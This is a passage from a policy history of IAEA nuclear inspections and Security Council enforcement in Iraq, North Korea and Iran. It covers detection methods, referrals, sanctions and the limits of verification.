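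The inspectors also removed the highly enriched reactor fuel that Iraq had planned to turn into a bomb in 1990, which closed Iraq's quickest route to a weapon. Under ordinary safeguards, they would have counted the fuel and left it in place. The fresh and lightly used fuel left between November 1991 and June 1992. The more radioactive fuel was harder to move and left in two shipments, the second in February 1994. Kay told Sutterlin that governments on the Security Council wanted the fuel out of Iraq, but only Russia was willing to take it, and only for payment.

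The agency had expected a short job, so its Iraq team started with three professionals and borrowed other inspectors as needed. Baute recalls that after many people left at the end of 1993, only the team leader remained to provide continuity. In August 1994 the agency opened a permanent office in Baghdad, and from then on its inspectors could visit any site without warning.

### The defection of Hussein Kamel

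Iraq was still hiding information when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995. The government expected him to reveal it and tried to do so first. It handed over large quantities of documents on centrifuges and bomb design, and said that Kamel had hidden them without its knowledge. It also began letting inspectors question anyone involved, whereas it had usually allowed them to question only a spokesperson on each technical subject. Iraq issued a new full declaration in September 1996 and revised it until March 1998. The IAEA found no significant differences between that account and its own.

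Inspectors had destroyed nearly all the important equipment by the time of the defection, which people sometimes cite as evidence that inspections had failed. Only a few more items turned up afterwards. Baute maintains that inspectors had also uncovered the broad extent of the programme well before 1995. They had therefore dismantled the programme while Iraq was still lying about it, but they could not be confident of that until they had seen the hidden papers. They obtained those papers more because of a family quarrel in Saddam's circle than through their own powers.

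### The end of inspections in 1998

By late 1998 the IAEA had concluded that Iraq could no longer produce a significant amount of bomb material. No major nuclear disarmament issues remained, according to an IAEA report in the Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*. The agency still had questions about how far Iraq had got with weapon design and centrifuges, how much foreign help it had received, and whether it had given up its weapons effort for good. According to an assessment carried by FAS, Iraq still had its scientists and might build a weapon before inspectors noticed if it could obtain bomb material from abroad.

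Iraq gained little from the progress on nuclear weapons. Resolution 687 tied the end of the oil embargo to chemical and biological weapons and missiles as well, and UNSCOM was still in dispute with Iraq over those. Any permanent member could also block the Council from agreeing that Iraq had complied. By 1998 Saddam believed that Iraq had done what the resolutions required and that the sanctions would continue anyway, according to *Regime Strategic Intent* by the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion.

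In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with both inspection bodies, UNSCOM and the IAEA. UNSCOM decided in December to withdraw its staff. The IAEA relied on UNSCOM for transport and other support, so its inspectors left too, on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes.

For the next four years, IAEA staff visited Iraq once a year under the country's ordinary safeguards agreement to check uranium they had left there under seal. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, warned in an IAEA statement that these visits were no substitute for the inspections the Council had ordered. Baute writes that, with no inspectors stationed in Iraq, governments accepted even the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence as true.

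### The report of 7 March 2003

In September 2002, with the United States threatening war, Iraq agreed to let inspectors return. On 8 November the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq 30 days to produce a complete new declaration of its weapons programmes and told inspectors to resume work within 45 days. They returned on 27 November. UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, handled the non-nuclear weapons.

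American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could build a bomb by the end of the decade. ElBaradei reported otherwise to the Council on 7 March 2003, in a statement published as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". ElBaradei then went through the main pieces of evidence against Iraq:

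- **Aluminium tubes.** Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes and said they were for rockets. Inspectors compared this with design papers, purchase records and the minutes of Iraqi committees. They found that engineers had first set the tubes' specifications before 1987 by measuring imported rockets. The agency concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.
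- **Uranium from Niger.** Several governments had supplied documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium to Iraq. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with real letters from Niger's government and found that they were forgeries.
- **New buildings.** Satellite images showed construction at several sites since 1998. Inspectors found no nuclear work in any of the buildings.

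The agency was still examining Iraq's purchases of magnets, and ElBaradei said inspections would continue. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq 13 days later.

The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapon design since 1991. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme that year, RFE/RL reported. Much of the group's evidence came from captured officials, who had reason to play down their part, but its analysts checked their statements against Iraqi documents. The group also had a strong incentive to find a weapons programme, since its government had gone to war over one.

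### Whether the method depended on a lost war

ElBaradei told Newsweek in 2004 that sanctions and inspections together had disarmed Iraq. The 1991 bombing also contributed by wrecking the main enrichment plant at Tarmiya. But inspectors found and destroyed what the bombing had missed, removed the fuel, and watched for signs of new work for several years.

Iraq arguably accepted these inspections only because it had lost a war. No undefeated government would let foreigners blow up its laboratories, and the Security Council would rarely agree to order it. Baute, who thinks the inspections were a success, calls the inspectors' access "dream conditions". Even so, they needed nearly three years to clear out the equipment and more than four to get the missing papers. Their authority also needed repeated military backing. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* lists obstruction of inspectors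 among the reasons for several brief American military actions between 1991 and 1998.

The objection convincingly explains how the Council got such powers, but less convincingly why Iraq complied with them. In 2002 Iraq reopened its sites without having lost another war, though a large army was gathering on its borders. ElBaradei thought that growing international pressure might explain why cooperation improved in the last weeks before the invasion. A believable threat of force may therefore be enough to secure compliance, but few governments can keep an army in position for years while inspectors work.

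### The cost to Iraqi civilians

Between the crises, the main pressure on Iraq was the embargo, and ordinary Iraqis bore most of it. The economy reached its lowest point in 1995, according to the Iraq Survey Group. The next year the government accepted a UN scheme that let it sell oil to pay for food and other civilian goods. Researchers still disagree about how many children died as a result of the sanctions, partly because surveys after the invasion did not find the steep rise in deaths reported in the 1990s.

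Kay's inspections depended on the sanctions, but he came to think the sanctions should end. He told Sutterlin that officials and the army could protect themselves from the embargo, while it ruined the middle class, the group most likely to challenge Saddam. Kay would have offered to lift the sanctions permanently in return for specific concessions, with limited military action if Iraq refused. But he also acknowledged that once the United States and its allies were unwilling to use much force, inspectors had no leverage other than the sanctions.

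Saddam's government also evaded the embargo, making about $11 billion outside the UN's controls through smuggling, kickbacks and private trade deals with other governments. The Iraq Survey Group judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice. A more selective embargo might have done less harm and lasted longer, especially if the Council had eased it when the IAEA finished its work on the nuclear equipment.

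### What a correct report could not do

The IAEA's findings in March 2003 were correct, but they did not affect the decision to invade. The agency could report to the Security Council, but neither body could make the United States wait. Baute also blames the agency for publicizing its work so poorly in the 1990s that few policymakers in 2002 knew how much of Iraq's nuclear programme it had dismantled.

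Defenders of the war can answer that a clean report in March 2003 did not guarantee Iraq's compliance in later years. The Survey Group found that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes, including a nuclear one, once sanctions ended. It also found plans for missiles with ranges far beyond the Council's 150-kilometre limit. On this view, inspections worked only while an army stood ready to invade, and Saddam could wait for it to withdraw.

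That is a serious problem with relying on inspections alone, but the IAEA had planned for it. Resolution 715 provided for monitoring with no end date, and the agency intended to keep cameras on important machinery and continue surprise visits. *UN Inspections in Iraq*, written while inspectors were still at work there, argued that such monitoring would make it extremely difficult for Iraq to develop weapons unnoticed. But governments would have had to fund and support the monitoring for as long as Saddam was in power, which they had failed to do after 1998.

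The invasion that removed Saddam also ended the monitoring. The United States barred IAEA inspectors from returning to their Council-ordered work, according to RFE/RL (2004). By October 2004, satellite images had shown the agency that entire buildings once used in the nuclear programme had been dismantled. The precision equipment inside them had disappeared.

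## North Korea: detection, referral, withdrawal and the bomb

In 1992, within months of their first visit, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had made a false declaration, partly by using techniques they had just developed in Iraq. The Board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993, 1994 and 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb.

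### What the samples showed

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but it took more than six years. Meanwhile, American satellites photographed a small reactor and a very large unfinished building at Yongbyon, north of the capital, Pyongyang. The inspectors, who had been taken by surprise in Iraq, arrived in North Korea expecting trouble.

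The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and North Korea submitted its opening inventory on 4 May. Officials told Hans Blix, who visited that month, that the large building, which was a reprocessing plant, was a "Radiochemical Laboratory". They said they had used it once, in the spring of 1990, to separate about 100 grams of plutonium (about an eightieth of a significant quantity) from a few damaged fuel rods.

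Inspectors sampled the plutonium and liquid waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant. Reprocessing always leaves a trace of plutonium in the waste. If North Korea had processed only one batch, the plutonium in the waste should have matched the plutonium in the store.

Laboratories can check this because plutonium has several isotopes. Plutonium-239 forms first, and some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240, so the ratio between the two identifies a batch of fuel. At Yongbyon the ratios did not match, and Albright said in a later talk that even two waste tanks differed from each other.

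Measuring americium-241 in the samples also showed when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at about 5 percent a year, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. If all of it had been separated in the spring of 1990, every sample would have contained about two years' worth of americium. Instead, the samples pointed to separations in 1989 and 1991 as well.

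The results showed that the declaration understated North Korea's plutonium, but not by how much. The undeclared plutonium could have amounted to grams or kilograms, according to the United Nations. Albright thought there might have been enough for one or two weapons. The best way to determine the amount was to examine the rest of the waste, because dissolving more fuel leaves more waste.

### The refused special inspection

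The agency believed that two undeclared sites at Yongbyon held such waste. Blix first tried to get inspectors in without a confrontation. Findlay recounts that Blix telephoned the chief inspector at Yongbyon, who then asked North Korean officials to amend their declaration. In December 1992 Blix asked for "visits" to the two sites, a less accusatory term than "special inspection". North Korea might have misunderstood rules that were new to it, so the agency gave it a chance to correct its declaration.

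North Korea maintained that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused. At a closed meeting on 22 February, the Board saw American satellite images of a trench running from the reprocessing plant to an underground waste tank. No government had shared intelligence with the Board in this way before. North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake.

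Brazil, China, India and Russia were reluctant to order North Korea to accept the inspection, but the Board agreed unanimously on 25 February that access was "essential and urgent", the wording that obliges a state to act without delay. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT to defend its "supreme interests".

The Board found North Korea in noncompliance on 1 April by 28 votes to 2. China and Libya voted against, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained. Because it relied on paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreement, the Board did not have to establish how much plutonium was missing.

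The Security Council took more than a month to adopt Resolution 825, which it passed on 11 May. The resolution "called upon" North Korea to comply; Findlay writes that China had opposed demanding compliance. It contained no sanctions or deadline. Even so, North Korea's atomic energy minister called the resolution a "grave encroachment" on national sovereignty and an obstacle to further talks, according to Blix's report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993).

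On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Blix concluded that the safeguards agreement still applied. North Korea occasionally let inspectors in to service their cameras and seals but would not let them carry out full inspections. When a team arrived in August, officials would let it change only tapes and batteries. The agency could record what happened at known buildings but still could not answer the original question.

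### The crisis of 1994

North Korea destroyed a second source of evidence in May and June 1994, when it unloaded the fuel from its small reactor. The core held about 8,000 rods. Inspectors wanted to set some aside and record each one's position in the core, because measurements of those rods could reveal the reactor's history.

If the rods had been in the reactor since it started in 1986, they would show eight years of use. If North Korea had replaced the core during a long shutdown in 1989, they would show only about five, leaving a whole earlier load of fuel to account for. North Korea removed the rods quickly and mixed them up, so inspectors could still count them but could no longer tell where in the core each had been.

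On 10 June the Board found that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance" and reported it to the Council again. The Board also stopped the agency's technical assistance to the country, except for medical projects. North Korea left the IAEA three days later. It had built both the reactor and the reprocessing plant itself, so it could run them without the agency's help.

The United States began consulting other Council members about sanctions. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and one of its negotiators had already warned that Seoul would become a "sea of fire". The Pentagon drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. American officials thought an attack would probably destroy the plants, but expected it to start a war. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, the military estimated that the first three months of such a war would cause 52,000 American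 and 490,000 South Korean military casualties.

Former US President Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang in mid-June, and North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to freeze the programme while the two governments negotiated. Carter announced this on television while White House officials were discussing whether to send more troops to South Korea. Kim died in July, but the talks continued under his son, Kim Jong Il.

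### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would stop operating or building its reactors, close the reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle all these facilities. In return, the United States would organize the supply of two light-water reactors, the type most countries with nuclear power use, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The two sides would also move towards normal relations.

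Under the deal, North Korea did not have to let the IAEA settle the history of its plutonium, the question that had started the crisis, until much of the first new reactor was complete. It then had to satisfy the agency before it could receive the key nuclear parts.

IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously from November 1994 to December 2002 and monitored five frozen facilities, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022). The unloaded fuel rods remained at Yongbyon in sealed containers.

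Supporters of the deal can point to the plutonium that North Korea did not make. It had been building a larger reactor, due for completion in 1995, that could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms a year, but never finished it. At that rate, the reactor would have produced 280 to 350 kilograms by the end of 2002, or about 35 to 44 significant quantities. This is a high estimate, because North Korea's economy collapsed in the mid-1990s and the reactor might have been late or unreliable. Long neglect also damaged the plant that made reactor fuel, where inspectors found badly corroded equipment in 2002.

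Critics objected to giving reactors to a country that had broken its safeguards agreement, especially as light-water reactors also produce plutonium. The two planned reactors would have discharged about 500 kilograms of it a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. However, North Korea could not have used that plutonium without reprocessing the spent fuel, and its only known reprocessing plant was shut and under inspection. Unlike its own reactors, the new ones would also have depended on foreign suppliers for fuel.

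A stronger criticism is that the deal still did not let inspectors carry out the full safeguards agreement. Mohamed ElBaradei, then a senior IAEA official, complained that it therefore put North Korea in an "automatic state of noncompliance". In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (1996), Blix reported no progress on preserving the information needed to check the 1992 declaration. The inspectors watching five buildings at Yongbyon also had no means of finding a centrifuge workshop elsewhere.

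The freeze stopped North Korea's only known route to a bomb for eight years, which neither the referrals nor the threat of sanctions had done. But the fuel rods and the plant that could extract their plutonium were still in the country, so North Korea could resume its plutonium program within months if the deal failed.

### The enrichment dispute and withdrawal from the NPT

The deal failed over uranium enrichment. In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, but North Korea later denied making the admission. The IAEA wrote to Pyongyang on two consecutive days to ask for an explanation and received no answer. In November the United States and its partners decided to stop the fuel oil deliveries.

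In December 2002 North Korea ended the freeze and told inspectors to remove their seals and cameras and to leave. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993.

NPT members have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the IAEA has acted as though the safeguards agreement remains in force. A Director General told the Board that the agency's responsibilities were uncertain without guidance from the treaty's members. If the withdrawal was valid, a 1977 agreement would apply instead, but it covered only a research reactor and a small related facility.

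On 12 February 2003 the Board found North Korea "further in non-compliance" and reported it to the Security Council. No member voted against, and Russia and Cuba abstained. The Council could not agree on any action. China preferred negotiations and hosted talks from August 2003 with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia.

North Korea reprocessed the stored fuel rods while these efforts went on. The rods contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, or between three and four significant quantities. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

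American suspicions about enrichment turned out to be justified. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting group, including the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. But the visitors learned that construction of the hall had begun only in 2009. In 2002 enrichment was a more distant danger than the fuel rods, and by stopping the oil, Washington and its partners gave North Korea a reason, or an excuse, to resume the faster route to a bomb. Defenders of the decision can reasonably object that continuing the deal unchanged would have rewarded North Korea for cheating, but the United States had no other way ready to keep the rods under seal.

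### Sanctions after the bomb

The Security Council imposed sanctions after each of North Korea's six nuclear tests:

| Test | Resolution | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and in nuclear and missile goods, and on luxury imports |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | Ban on all arms exports, wider cargo inspections, a panel of experts to monitor sanctions |
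| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | Restrictions on banking and transfers of cash |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | Inspection of all cargo, limits on exports of coal and iron |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | A firm ceiling on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | Ban on textile exports, ceiling on imports of refined oil |

The Council added other measures after missile launches. In December 2017 it cut refined oil imports to 500,000 barrels a year and told other countries to send North Korean workers home within two years.

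These resolutions also formally gave the IAEA some of the powers it had once had in Iraq. They require North Korea to abandon its weapons and, beyond its safeguards obligations, to give inspectors access to any people, documents and facilities the agency considers necessary. But North Korea, unlike Iraq, had not lost a war, and no inspector has ever used those rights.

Inspectors returned in 2007, after North Korea accepted another freeze in exchange for fuel oil and other benefits. In July the IAEA confirmed that the plants at Yongbyon were shut. Inspectors also saw equipment for turning plutonium into metal, a step towards making bomb parts. North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008, but talks then stalled over how to verify the rest of the programme. In April 2009, after the Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea ended all cooperation, and the last inspectors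 left on 16 April.

The first sanctions did too little harm to North Korea's wider economy to make it change course, but those of 2016 and 2017 were much more severe. At a summit with President Donald Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father in 2011, offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift most of these later sanctions. Trump refused, partly because North Korea had enrichment plants elsewhere. The offer suggests that the sanctions had given other governments some bargaining power. But by then North Korea had tested what it called a hydrogen bomb, and it was offering to give up only part of its capacity to make more weapons while keeping those it had.

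### The end of the UN panel

The panel of experts set up in 2009 investigated how North Korea evaded sanctions, for instance by transferring oil between ships at sea and stealing cryptocurrency. It could not punish anyone, but its reports named ships, companies and countries. Members of the Council's sanctions committee sometimes tried to keep its findings from the public. Its 2011 report went unpublished because the members disagreed, according to *UN Panel of Experts DPRK 2011 Report*, a summary by the National Committee on North Korea, an American organization.

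Unity on the Council broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That May, Russia and China vetoed new sanctions over North Korean missile launches. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which expired at the end of April. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. By then North Korea was supplying Russia with artillery shells and missiles, in breach of the sanctions that Russia had voted for and the panel monitored.

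The sanctions remain in force. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries formed their own monitoring team in October 2024. It can publish evidence, but it lacks the panel's UN mandate, and Russia and China do not take part.

### What the IAEA can see now

Since 2009 the IAEA has monitored North Korea from outside the country, using satellite images, state media and reports from rare visitors. Analysts look for signs that a building is in use. For example, steam from a heating plant and deliveries of chemicals indicated that North Korea was reprocessing spent fuel from January to September 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025). The IAEA acknowledges that without access it cannot even confirm what a building is for.

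Enrichment is particularly hard to measure from above. North Korea told visitors in 2010 that the centrifuge hall had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year and made low-enriched fuel for a power reactor. The same machines could instead have produced about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, somewhat more than one significant quantity, and the building would have looked much the same. The agency saw North Korea double the building's floor area from 2013 and start another extension in 2021, but could not determine what that extension was for.

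North Korea has since expanded enrichment much faster. In its annual report for 2026, the IAEA described a new enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The hall that visitors saw in 2010 had six. If the new cascades are the same size, the building could hold more than 9,000 centrifuges. The IAEA also reported signs that an annex at Kangson, a second enrichment site near Pyongyang, had been operating since January, according to The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026).

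In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that North Korea had added another extension to the original Yongbyon plant in about six weeks (ABC News, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, 2026). A South Korean minister had said the previous year that the North was running four enrichment sites.

Estimates of North Korea's arsenal are rough because they depend on assumptions about how many centrifuges are running, how well they work and how much material goes into each bomb. Shim's *North Korea sharply boosting nuclear weapons capacity, IAEA chief says* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, reports that Grossi put the arsenal at "a few dozen warheads" in April 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough material for up to 40 more. Grossi said any increase in production was "not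 easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

Trump said in November 2026 that he wanted to meet Kim again. Kim had earlier said he could return to talks if the United States dropped its "hostile policy" and respected North Korea's status as a nuclear state.

### Why enforcement failed

In 1992 the IAEA detected North Korea's false declaration early, when the country had at most enough plutonium for one or two bombs. This success was limited, because inspectors found the discrepancy at a plant that North Korea had let them enter, while foreign intelligence uncovered the enrichment programme. Still, the Security Council had a formal finding from the Board by April 1993, which left it thirteen years to act before the first nuclear test.

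China's position explains much of the delay. China borders North Korea, has long been its main trading partner and can veto any sanctions. It opposed North Korea's nuclear weapons, but worried more that harsh pressure would bring down the government and cause a flood of refugees, or start a war on China's border. But according to Oberdorfer, Chinese diplomats warned Pyongyang in June 1994 that China might not be able to stop sanctions, shortly before Kim Il Sung agreed to the freeze. After 2006 China voted for every round of nuclear sanctions, although it often weakened them first and enforced them unevenly.

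Military action risked retaliation against Seoul, which is about 50 kilometres from the border and within range of North Korean artillery. About half of South Korea's people live in or around the city. North Korea could therefore deter an attack on Yongbyon long before it had a nuclear weapon. Israel had faced no comparable threat when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. A strike might also have missed any plutonium North Korea had already hidden.

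The NPT's exit clause helped North Korea, though it probably mattered less than China or Seoul. The clause let the government answer a request for access with a threat to leave, and other countries then negotiated to keep it in the treaty. When it left in 2003, it could argue that inspectors no longer had a right to return. Yet it had refused the special inspection while still a full member, and the Council could have imposed sanctions whether or not the withdrawal was valid.

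Goldschmidt's proposed standing resolution on states that leave the NPT after a noncompliance finding would have applied to North Korea's withdrawal in 2003. It would not have applied to the withdrawal notice of March 1993, which North Korea gave 20 days before the Board's finding. In 2003 North Korea might have had to surrender its Soviet-supplied research reactor, but not the reactor that made the plutonium for its weapons, because it had built that one itself.

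## Iran from 2002 to 2013: disclosure, referral and sanctions

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Within 15 months IAEA inspectors had documented about 18 years of undeclared work. The Board took nearly two more years to call it noncompliance, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

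### What inspectors found

American officials already knew about at least some of the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). The IAEA had worried that Iran was withholding information but had never found Iran in violation. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz for about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant there for more than 50,000. At Arak it planned a 40-megawatt reactor whose spent fuel would contain plutonium well suited to weapons.

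Iran's breaches concerned uranium that it had imported, processed and enriched without telling the IAEA. Building the Natanz plants in secret was not clearly a breach, because Iran had not yet accepted the agency's 1992 rule on early design information. Without that rule, it had to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

Iran first said that its engineers had developed centrifuges from published sources and computer models, without testing them on uranium. IAEA specialists saw the machines and concluded that this was impossible, according to agency reports enclosed with Annan's *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*. Iran did not let inspectors take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, until August 2003, after it had renovated a building there. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium.

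Inspectors had also noticed that 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas was missing. Iran blamed leaking valves, then admitted in October that it had used the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye. It had bought centrifuge drawings through a secret supply network in 1987 and parts for 500 machines in the mid-1990s.

Director General Mohamed ElBaradei summarized the evidence on 10 November in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Besides the centrifuge work, Iran had spent 12 years trying to enrich uranium with lasers and separated a small amount of plutonium. The quantities were mostly small, but the work covered the most sensitive steps in making bomb material.

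### Why the Board waited

ElBaradei wrote of "breaches" instead of "noncompliance", and reported no evidence so far that the undeclared work was part of a weapons programme. This wording made it easier for the Board to avoid a formal finding of noncompliance, but Goldschmidt thinks the Board avoided one mainly because of Iran's deal with Britain, France and Germany.

The three foreign ministers had visited Tehran on 21 October. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, sign the Additional Protocol and answer the agency's questions. In return, the ministers said that full implementation should allow the IAEA's Board to resolve the matter. Iran understood this as a promise not to seek a referral that November. The Board's resolution of 26 November 2003 "strongly deplores" the breaches but welcomes the suspension. The Board said it would meet at once to consider all its options if further serious failures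 came to light. Early in 2004 inspectors learned that Iran had left a more advanced centrifuge design out of its supposedly full disclosure, but the Board still did not refer the case.

Iran and the Europeans disagreed about what Iran had suspended. Iran kept making centrifuge parts for a time, so in November 2004 the Europeans negotiated a more detailed list that covered manufacture, assembly and testing. Meanwhile, Iran was starting up a plant at Esfahan that made uranium gas for centrifuges. But it shut down its first cascade of 164 centrifuges in November 2003 and did not feed uranium into centrifuges again until February 2006. The talks delayed enrichment itself by more than two years.

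According to Langenbach, writing for NTI, the Europeans wanted "objective guarantees" that Iran would not build weapons, and urged it to eventually give up enrichment. In March 2005 Iran offered to limit enrichment instead, starting with a plant of about 3,000 centrifuges, but the Europeans did not accept. In August, under its new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran restarted the Esfahan plant.

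### The finding and the referral

The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela opposed and 12 members abstaining, including Russia and China. In its resolution, the Board relied on breaches that ElBaradei had reported in November 2003 and acknowledged good progress in correcting them. The main change since that report was that Iran had broken its voluntary suspension.

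The United States and its allies put off the referral partly to win over Russia, which proposed enriching Iran's uranium at a jointly owned plant in Russia. Iran insisted on keeping at least a pilot plant at home, and in January 2006 it removed the IAEA's seals at Natanz. Russia and China then agreed to support a referral if the Security Council took no action until after the Board's March meeting, the Arms Control Association reported. Egypt delayed the vote by insisting on a clause aimed at Israel's nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a call for a Middle East free of all weapons of mass destruction, according to DW.

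On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, with five abstentions. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had previously abstained, voted in favour.

Iran retaliated for the referral by ceasing to apply the Additional Protocol. On 12 February, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed the cameras and seals that the basic safeguards agreement did not require. Inspectors could still monitor the uranium at Natanz, but they lost much of their view of the workshops that made centrifuges. The referral gave the Security Council a case to act on, but Iran's response made it harder for inspectors to find out whether it was building another plant.

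### Iran's claim that the referral was illegal

Iran's foreign minister set out its legal case in a March 2008 letter that Khazaee (2008), its ambassador to the UN, circulated there. He argued that noncompliance under the IAEA's Statute means diversion to military use, which inspectors had never reported. ElBaradei had repeatedly confirmed that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful use. The minister also argued that the Security Council had never determined that Iran's programme threatened the peace, and could not turn voluntary steps such as the suspension into legal duties.

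Goldschmidt replies that a report of "breaches" was enough, as it had been for Libya, because Iran had failed for many years to declare nuclear material in circumstances where a military purpose was plausible. ElBaradei's assurances also covered only declared material. The agency was investigating because it could not say whether Iran had more.

Iran's complaint about the Council is more substantial, because none of the resolutions expressly determined that there was a threat to the peace, although they invoked Chapter VII. But the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions and gives those obligations priority over other treaties. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), an American think tank, argued that once the Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, it could no longer rely on its right to enrich under the NPT.

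Iran could also argue that the Board's decision was political. The Board had treated South Korea and Egypt more mildly, though inspectors saw no sign of a military role or systematic concealment in either country. The Board had also waited to make its finding against Iran until Iran resumed work that was legal if declared. The timing does not make the finding wrong, but it helped Iran present the case as a dispute over enrichment rather than concealment.

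### Six resolutions and a growing programme

The Council passed six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. The table lists them with figures from the IAEA inspection reports nearest each date. The stock is the weight of uranium gas enriched to less than 5 percent.

| Resolution | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Main new demands and measures | Centrifuges | Enriched stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
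| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Suspend enrichment by 31 August; no sanctions | 164 | Negligible |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Suspend heavy-water work too; ban on nuclear and missile supplies, asset freezes | About 330 | Negligible |
| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports, more asset freezes | About 1,000, many not yet running | Negligible |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Travel bans, scrutiny of banks, some cargo inspections | About 3,000 running | Under 200 kg |
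| 1835, September 2008 | 15–0–0 | None; repeated earlier demands | About 3,800 running | 480 kg |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Stop work on nuclear-capable missiles; ban on heavy weapons sales to Iran, wider limits on shipping and finance | About 3,900 running, 8,500 installed | 2,400 kg |

Russia and China supported every resolution but weakened most of them first. JURIST's *UN Security Council adopts weakened Iran resolution* (2006) reported that in July 2006 they secured further Council discussion before any sanctions. Resolution 1737 exempted the power reactor that Russia was building for Iran at Bushehr. After Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008, the Council could agree only to restate its earlier demands. None of the resolutions banned Iran's oil exports, on which China relied.

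In September 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, days before the United States, Britain and France announced it publicly. Iran claimed it had met its obligations because it had told the IAEA in 2007 that it was going back to the old 180-day rule for declaring new plants. The safeguards agreement does not let a state change such arrangements on its own. The Board called Iran's failure to report Fordow "inconsistent with" those arrangements, but made no new finding of noncompliance.

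The last resolution was the hardest to pass because Iran had just accepted part of what other governments wanted. In October 2009 they had proposed that Iran send 1,200 kilograms of its enriched uranium, then about three-quarters of its stock, abroad in exchange for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Iran did not carry out the exchange, and in February 2010 it began enriching to 20 percent, saying that it would make the fuel itself.

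Turkey and Brazil persuaded Iran to accept a similar swap in May 2010, but by then the 1,200 kilograms to be swapped was only half of Iran's stock, and Iran planned to keep enriching to 20 percent. The United States, France and Russia objected, according to Deutsche Welle's *Iran rebuked* (2010). Turkey and Brazil voted against Resolution 1929, and Lebanon abstained. All three argued that the swap could have helped diplomacy and that sanctions meant diplomacy had failed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010).

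### The investigation of past weapons work

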